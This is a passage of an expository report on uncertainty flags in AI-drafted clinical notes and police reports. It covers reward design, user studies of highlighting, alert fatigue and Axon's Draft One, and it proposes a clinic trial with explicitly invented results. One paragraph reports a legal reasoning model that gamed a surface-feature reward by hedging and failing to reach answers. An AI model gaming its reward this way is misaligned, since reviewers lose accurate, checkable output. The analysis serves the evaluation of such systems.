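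The reward also allows far more guessing than a clinic should. If a word has a chance *s* of being right, writing it earns 2*s* − 1 on average, while a placeholder earns about −0.51. The model therefore scores better on average by writing any word with more than a 25% chance of being right. Even with no penalty for placeholders, the threshold would rise only to 50%. To train a scribe for drug doses, a developer would have to raise the deduction for wrong words.

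### How trained flags go wrong

A model can learn to hedge everything if its training doesn't penalize hedging. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose reward depended on surface features of its text and included no penalty for failing to commit to an answer. The share of its responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, and many responses used up the available space without reaching an answer, which also lowered accuracy. The equivalent in a record would be a note with "please verify" on every line. A developer can guard against this by reducing the reward for every flag to account for the work of checking it, and by testing the model on clean recordings, where nearly all flags are false alarms.

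Vague wording is harder to penalise because it can't turn out to be wrong. "The dose may need confirming" is true whether the dose was 5 mg or 15 mg, and even if it was perfectly audible. Zhang and colleagues excluded methods that express doubt in phrases such as "I believe" from their comparison because no automatic test could compare them with numerical scores. To be scored, a flag has to identify a span and make a claim about it, such as "the number at 04:12 is inaudible" or "this number has a 20% chance of being wrong". The software can then put the flag into plain words for the reader.

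When a model hedges in the text of a record, readers may mistake its doubt for the speaker's. Rewarding all hedges would encourage this, while penalizing them could teach the model to delete a doctor's "probably". The reward should treat the speaker's hedges as part of the correct text and score the model's doubts only when they appear in a separate flag.

A model trained to treat every difference from a reference text as an error will learn to flag trivia. *RAS* replaced every mismatched word with a placeholder, so "OK" for "okay" would count as an error, just as "15" for "5" does, unless the spellings are standardised first. Translation has the same problem, because an editor may replace a good phrase with one she likes better. A developer can have annotators mark only differences that could change what a reader does, and weight those by the loss *L* in the cost rule. This takes more work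 than an automatic comparison, but it avoids training the model to direct reviewers to harmless spelling differences.

Finally, confidence that is accurate on familiar material may be less accurate on new material. RLCR was much less well calibrated on other question sets, and *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* found that RLCR's calibration lead on familiar material did not carry over to new material. A scribe trained on audiobooks or trivia could easily be overconfident about a Spanish-speaking patient in a noisy clinic.

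The clinic can reset its threshold on its own notes, as CARE does for summaries, but confirming a strict threshold takes a lot of checking. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1.25% of unflagged items are wrong, someone has to check 239 randomly chosen ones and find no errors (0.9875²³⁹ ≈ 0.05). For drug doses, with a threshold of 0.05%, the same test requires about 6,000 items.

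## Do readers notice the flags, and do they then find the errors?

A flag on a wrong dose prevents harm only if the reviewer sees it, checks the dose against the recording and enters the right one. If reviewers see 90% of flags, check 70% of those they see, and correct 80% of the errors they check, they fix only about half of the flagged errors (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50). Reviewers also have to find the errors that carry no flag, and they may get worse at that if the flags take up their attention.

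Studies often merge these four outcomes. A count of edits to flagged words suggests that people saw the flags, but an edit can replace one wrong dose with another. The total number of corrected errors can stay the same even if flags lead reviewers to correct more of the marked errors and fewer of the unmarked ones. A reviewer who leaves a flagged word alone may have replayed the recording and found the word correct, or may never have looked at it.

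### Highlights in a live transcript

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested both the flags and the people using them. They first ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine speech recognisers, including Whisper and products from Amazon, Google and IBM, and flagged every word whose confidence score fell below a threshold. Between 41% and 55% of the flagged words were wrong (precision), and the flags caught between 36% and 64% of the wrong words (recall).

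A real product would probably do worse. The researchers used the threshold that worked best for each transcript, and nobody can find that threshold without already knowing where the errors are. They also left out the 7,489 words that the recognisers missed.

In the second part, 36 German speakers corrected three Whisper transcripts in which about 6% of the words were wrong. Each person worked once without highlights, once with a balanced number of highlights and once with many. The highlights were wavy red underlines like a spellchecker's. Participants could hear the audio only once.

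| | No highlights | Balanced | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted | None | About 4% | 13% to 21% |
| Errors removed | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Odds of editing a highlighted error, relative to other errors | – | 2.64 | 1.31 (could be chance) |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The differences in errors removed are small enough to be due to chance. Balanced highlights did attract edits to the errors they marked, while dense ones had no clear effect. The balanced highlights could have shifted people's attention without increasing the number of errors they fixed. As a rough calculation, if half of the errors had a balanced highlight, an odds ratio of 2.64 would mean that people fixed about 60% of the highlighted errors and 36% of the rest, compared with 47% of all errors when they had no highlights.

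Errors with low scores may be easier to spot even without highlights, because they often fit the sentence badly, and this could also explain the result. Kuhn and colleagues don't report how often people fixed the same errors without highlights, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

The lack of replay limits the result much more. In a clinic, the main use of a flag is to tell the reviewer which few seconds to play again, and these participants couldn't replay anything. Live correction is also hard work. In a companion study by the same researchers, *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), 60 people in groups of three corrected the speech recognition output for a ten-minute video, without confidence highlights. The groups cut the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, but they rated their workload at 44 out of 100, compared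 with 13 for people who only watched. Many said they couldn't follow what the speaker was saying.

The highlighting result therefore applies to live captions, and perhaps to someone who reads a transcript once while listening. We can infer little from it about a doctor who stops at "5 mg" and replays the recording from 04:12. Kuhn and colleagues think the scores would be ineffective for unhurried correction too, but they infer this from the scores' accuracy and did not test it on people. The professional translators who had the source text corrected more of the planted critical errors when they had highlights, so highlights may work better when readers can check the source.

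### Uncertainty shown with medical answers

Readers may not check an answer even when they have time to. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Four of the eight answers were right. None of the participants worked in medicine, but they could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

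The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. Everyone saw the same answers, but three of the groups also saw how uncertain the AI was. One group saw a single score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score on each step, and the third saw individual words shaded red, with darker red for more uncertainty.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
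|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | No clear change | No clear change |

Shaded words made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. People who saw the shading accepted 57% or 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% or 52% in the group without uncertainty information (the paper's text and table give slightly different figures). They also accepted more of the right answers, so their accuracy hardly changed.

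Showing people scores on reasoning steps led them to check outside sources less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. This group checked less even though it was less confident in its own answers than the group without uncertainty information, averaging 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25.

No display reliably improved accuracy. One reason may be that the scores were poor, since the researchers deliberately used the model's own uncalibrated estimates. The questions were also hard enough that checking didn't always help. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling highly confident got half the questions right.

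The experiment is better evidence of how uncertainty displays affect people's willingness to check than of how many errors a reviewer would find, because reviewing a record is a different task. The participants had to decide whether a medical claim was true, which may take expertise they lacked. A doctor reviewing a note has to decide whether it matches what somebody said, and she can often check that against a recording in seconds. She also corrects individual details instead of accepting or rejecting a whole answer.

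### Doctors who send drafts with errors in them

Doctors miss many errors in AI drafts that have no flags. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, each doctor missed the errors in two-thirds of these and sent them uncorrected. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

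Part of the explanation may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a simulation in which replies doctors wrote without AI differed significantly in content from both the AI's drafts and the replies doctors wrote with its help. A doctor who starts from a draft may never consider what she would have written without it.

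These simulations may overstate how many errors reach patients from message drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that most doctors and nurses in real clinics ignore most of the drafts. In three trials inside working record systems, staff used between 12% and 20% of them, though in one trial the share later rose to 36%. Low use is less likely to limit errors from a scribe, because every visit needs a note and the draft is already there.

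Review can also work well. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These reviewers may have done better than the doctors who missed two-thirds of errors because the errors were easier to see. A misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, while a language model's mistake usually reads well. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot.

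Neither result shows how well clinicians review scribe notes in daily work. *From authoring to editing* (2026), a paper on training doctors to use scribes, points out that human review protects the record only if the review happens and the reviewer is competent. According to the paper, the published evidence covers neither condition, because most evaluations measure time saved and workload. The small trial of CARE, the omission checker, is a partial exception.

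### What drug alerts suggest about too many flags

Hospitals have long experience with warnings that appear too often. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the record system may warn about an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each alert as the number grows. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, describes it as a shift from analysing alerts to dismissing them by rule of thumb. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), the danger is that doctors who get used to overriding false alerts also override the true ones.

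The July review cites a study of nurses in UK hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than those who received fewer than 10. This fits the idea that each extra alert weakens the rest, but can't prove it, because nurses on busy wards may get more alerts and also have less time to read them.

Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts, but many of those overrides may be correct. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), another review, gives override rates of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%, and treats such rates as a sign that clinicians have become desensitised. But it also describes a hospital whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode only the insignificant alerts would still have had an override rate of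 92%. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) also notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision.

To learn whether too many flags make reviewers careless, a clinic has to measure how often reviewers dismiss flags that mark real errors. The overall dismissal rate also includes flags that reviewers were right to dismiss, and a very low rate could mean that they are changing correct text because the software flagged it.

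The hospital withdrew its system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. That would leave about 12 per admission, of which at most a third could be important, since only about 4 of the original 48 were. Other remedies in the July review include ranking alerts by severity and requiring a reason for overriding the serious ones. Both would suit flags on doses and negations. A third remedy, software that hides the kinds of alerts each doctor tends to override, would be risky for records because a reviewer who carelessly skipped dose flags would stop receiving them.

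Drug alerts usually interrupt the doctor, but she can read past a highlight. Highlights may therefore annoy people less and be easier to miss, so we can't tell from the hospital figures how many highlights are too many. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiment, highlighting 13% to 21% of the words was already too much to guide people's edits.

### Blanks and deliberate errors in police reports

Software can refuse to accept a record until the reviewer has done something with it. Draft One, a program made by the police-equipment company Axon, turns body-camera audio into a draft police report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes three features of this kind:

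| Feature | What the officer must do | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "[INSERT]" blanks for details missing from the audio | Fill in or remove every blank before submitting | Whether the added detail is right |
| Deliberate errors, if the agency turns them on | Remove every absurd sentence before submitting or copying the draft | Whether the officer compared the rest with the recording |
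| A minimum amount of editing, if the agency turns it on | Change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Whether the changes corrected anything |

The blanks are the most useful of the three. They mark a gap where a weaker program might guess, and nobody can submit the report while one remains. But an officer can remove a blank without supplying the detail. Police Magazine lists removal among the ways Axon lets officers deal with a blank, and the EFF points out that this can be quick. According to the guide, clicking anywhere inside a blank selects all of it, so an officer can delete it with one click and one key. In the clinic, a blank for the amlodipine dose would force the doctor to notice the gap, but a doctor in a hurry could still type "5 mg" because it is the usual dose.

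The deliberate errors are meant to ensure that officers read the draft. Axon's examples include a spy network of trained squirrels and a suspect whose fate depends on rock-paper-scissors. An officer can delete these without looking at any footage, so they test only whether someone read those sentences. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, an American Civil Liberties Union paper, quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding, about the deliberate errors, that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

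A plausible planted error, such as a wrong street number, would better test whether officers check their reports, but it would also be more dangerous because an officer might believe it. The software would have to remove the error before the officer signed, and if that step failed, a false detail would stay in a legal record. Planting plausible errors in practice reports is safer.

The editing requirement could make a good report worse. With a 10% minimum, an officer has to change 40 words of a 400-word draft even if the only mistake is a wrong name, and any of the unnecessary changes could introduce an error. Axon counts moving words as a change, so an officer can also meet the requirement without reading closely. Agencies can choose to show a warning when the minimum isn't met instead of blocking the report.

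A more basic problem is that users may not be able to check the draft against the recording. Draft One can show the recording and transcript beside the draft, but new user roles don't include permission to play the recording unless an administrator grants it. Users without that permission can still generate a draft and read the transcript. If the transcript has "fifteen" where a witness said "fifty", the draft will probably repeat the error, and an officer without access to the recording will have only his memory to correct it. He must still type his name under a statement that he has reviewed the report in detail, unless the agency has changed the wording.

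### Do readers take unmarked text as checked?

Readers have some reason to trust unmarked text more. About 0.2% of the items that the best model in the first section left unflagged were wrong, compared with 1% of all items. With a weaker system the improvement is much smaller. If 60 of 1,000 words are wrong and the flags cover 36% of those errors, the lowest recall among the nine recognisers, about 38 errors remain unflagged and roughly 4% of the unmarked words are wrong. Pages from the two systems would look much the same to a reviewer, with a few marked words and a lot of unmarked text.

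It is therefore harmful for reviewers to relax over the unmarked text more than its error rate justifies. Some evidence suggests that flags change where people look. Kuhn and colleagues cite an older study in which markings influenced which words people corrected, drawing attention towards some errors and away from others. Their own results, split roughly into 60% and 36%, also suggest this, although the split relies on an assumed share of marked errors. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shaded words reassure people about the answer as a whole, which would explain why agreement rose.

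The evidence that people consciously believe unmarked text to be correct is weaker. Kuhn and colleagues' participants didn't rate the transcripts more highly when they had highlights. The average ratings were 5.9 out of 7 with no highlights, 5.8 with balanced highlights and 5.4 with dense ones. But the instructions had warned participants that unmarked words could be wrong, which a clinic's software may not do. In the medical experiment, shaded words didn't significantly raise people's stated confidence in the AI's answers, even though people agreed with the AI more often. Neither research team asked participants whether they thought someone or something had checked the unmarked words.

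In both experiments, people used AI output directly, so the results don't show how a later reader would understand a signed note. The next doctor might think a note with one "dose inaudible" flag had been checked more carefully than a note with no flags, and so trust its other details more. That would be reasonable if the clinic had checked every detail, but not if the software flags only doses. A clinic could add a line such as "Flags cover doses and names only", though someone would have to test whether readers pay attention to it.

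### A test that a clinic could run

The test needs errors whose positions the researchers know, some flagged and some not. It also needs a group that sees no flags. Without one, the researchers can't tell whether the flags made people worse at finding unflagged errors.

Suppose a hospital group recruits 120 clinicians and randomly assigns half to review notes with flags and half to review the same notes without them. Each clinician reviews 20 AI-drafted notes and can open the recording of each visit with one click. Before the test, two people compare every note with its recording and correct the errors they find. The researchers then plant one error in each of ten notes, such as a wrong dose, a dropped "not", a heart attack attributed to the wrong relative or a missing allergy.

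Each clinician in the flag group sees correct flags on five of the ten planted errors. The researchers rotate the flags so that each error is marked for half of the group, because otherwise the marked errors might happen to be the easy ones. They also put 20 flags on correct text, so the precision of the 25 flags is 20%, close to what the best model in the first section achieved. If every flag marked a real error, the clinicians would learn to trust the flags more than they should trust a real product's.

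The time limit should apply to the whole session, so that replaying one recording leaves less time for the other notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, 20 notes would take 90 minutes. If a clinic's doctors normally sign notes faster, it should base the limit on its own logs.

The planted errors must never reach a patient's file. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026) describes an isolated platform for testing AI tools that handle patient messages, and a scribe test could use a similar one.

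After the first session, everyone returns to ordinary work for eight weeks, with or without flags depending on their group, and then reviews 20 new notes. The second review is needed because people may soon stop looking at flags. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiment, seven of the 16 people who commented on the highlights said they ignored them after some time, even though they had used them for only two short recordings.

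The four outcomes need separate measures:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| The clinician sees the flag | Eye tracking, or a question after the note about which details had flags |
| She checks the passage | The software's log shows that she played the recording within ten seconds of it |
| She corrects it properly | The signed text matches the answer key |
| She finds unmarked errors | The share she corrects, compared with the same errors in the no-flag group |

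The answer key should accept "dose inaudible" wherever the recording doesn't make the dose clear, or the test will reward guessing. The researchers should also count correct details that clinicians changed to wrong ones, since false flags could cause such changes. Finally, they can gather evidence about later readers by giving the signed notes to other clinicians and asking which details they would act on without checking.

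The test needs a fairly large sample because it must detect harm as well as benefit. Villavicencio and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Under similar assumptions, 60 clinicians per group would give about the same chance of detecting a fall in corrected errors from 33% to 20%. A smaller test could detect a large benefit on marked errors but might miss the harm on unmarked ones, making the flags look safer than they are.

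One weakness is that the clinicians would be reviewing visits they hadn't attended. A doctor who was in the room may remember the dose without replaying anything. A smaller follow-up could measure how much memory helps by having doctors see actors playing patients and then review the notes from those visits.

### When flags help with some errors and hurt with others

In these invented results for the test, the no-flag group corrects about a third of the errors in the first session, a share similar to that of the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages.

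| | No-flag group, 600 errors | Flag group, 300 marked errors | Flag group, 300 unmarked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the flag | – | 282 (94%) | – |
| Checked the recording | 240 (40%) | 240 (80%) | 72 (24%) |
| Corrected the error, first session | 198 (33%) | 210 (70%) | 60 (20%) |
| Corrected the error, after eight weeks | 180 (30%) | 162 (54%) | 36 (12%) |

In the first session, the flag group corrected 270 of its 600 errors, or 45%, compared with 33% for the group without flags. The flag group's total was higher partly because the researchers chose to mark half of the errors. Clinicians with flags found far fewer of the unmarked errors than clinicians without them.

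A real system may mark fewer. Let *r* be its recall, *m* the share of marked errors that people correct, *u* the share of unmarked errors they correct, and *b* the share that people correct without flags. With flags, reviewers correct *rm* + (1 − *r*)*u* of all errors. Flags therefore help only if

*r* > (*b* − *u*)/(*m* − *u*).

The system needs a recall above 26% (0.13/0.50) in the first session. After eight weeks it needs more than 43% (0.18/0.42), because people have begun to overlook flagged errors and find even fewer of the unflagged ones.

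With a system whose recall is 36%, like the weakest of the nine recognisers, reviewers would at first correct about 38% of all errors with the flags and 33% without them. Eight weeks later, they would correct 27% with the flags and 30% without. The flags would by then be reducing the number of errors corrected, which a trial lasting one afternoon would not have shown.

The clinic should repeat the calculation for each kind of error. Flags might mark most wrong doses but almost no omissions, so a single average could hide the fact that reviewers caught more wrong doses but missed more omitted allergies. If the results show this pattern, the clinic could test a third group in which the flags stay hidden until the reviewer has read the note once.
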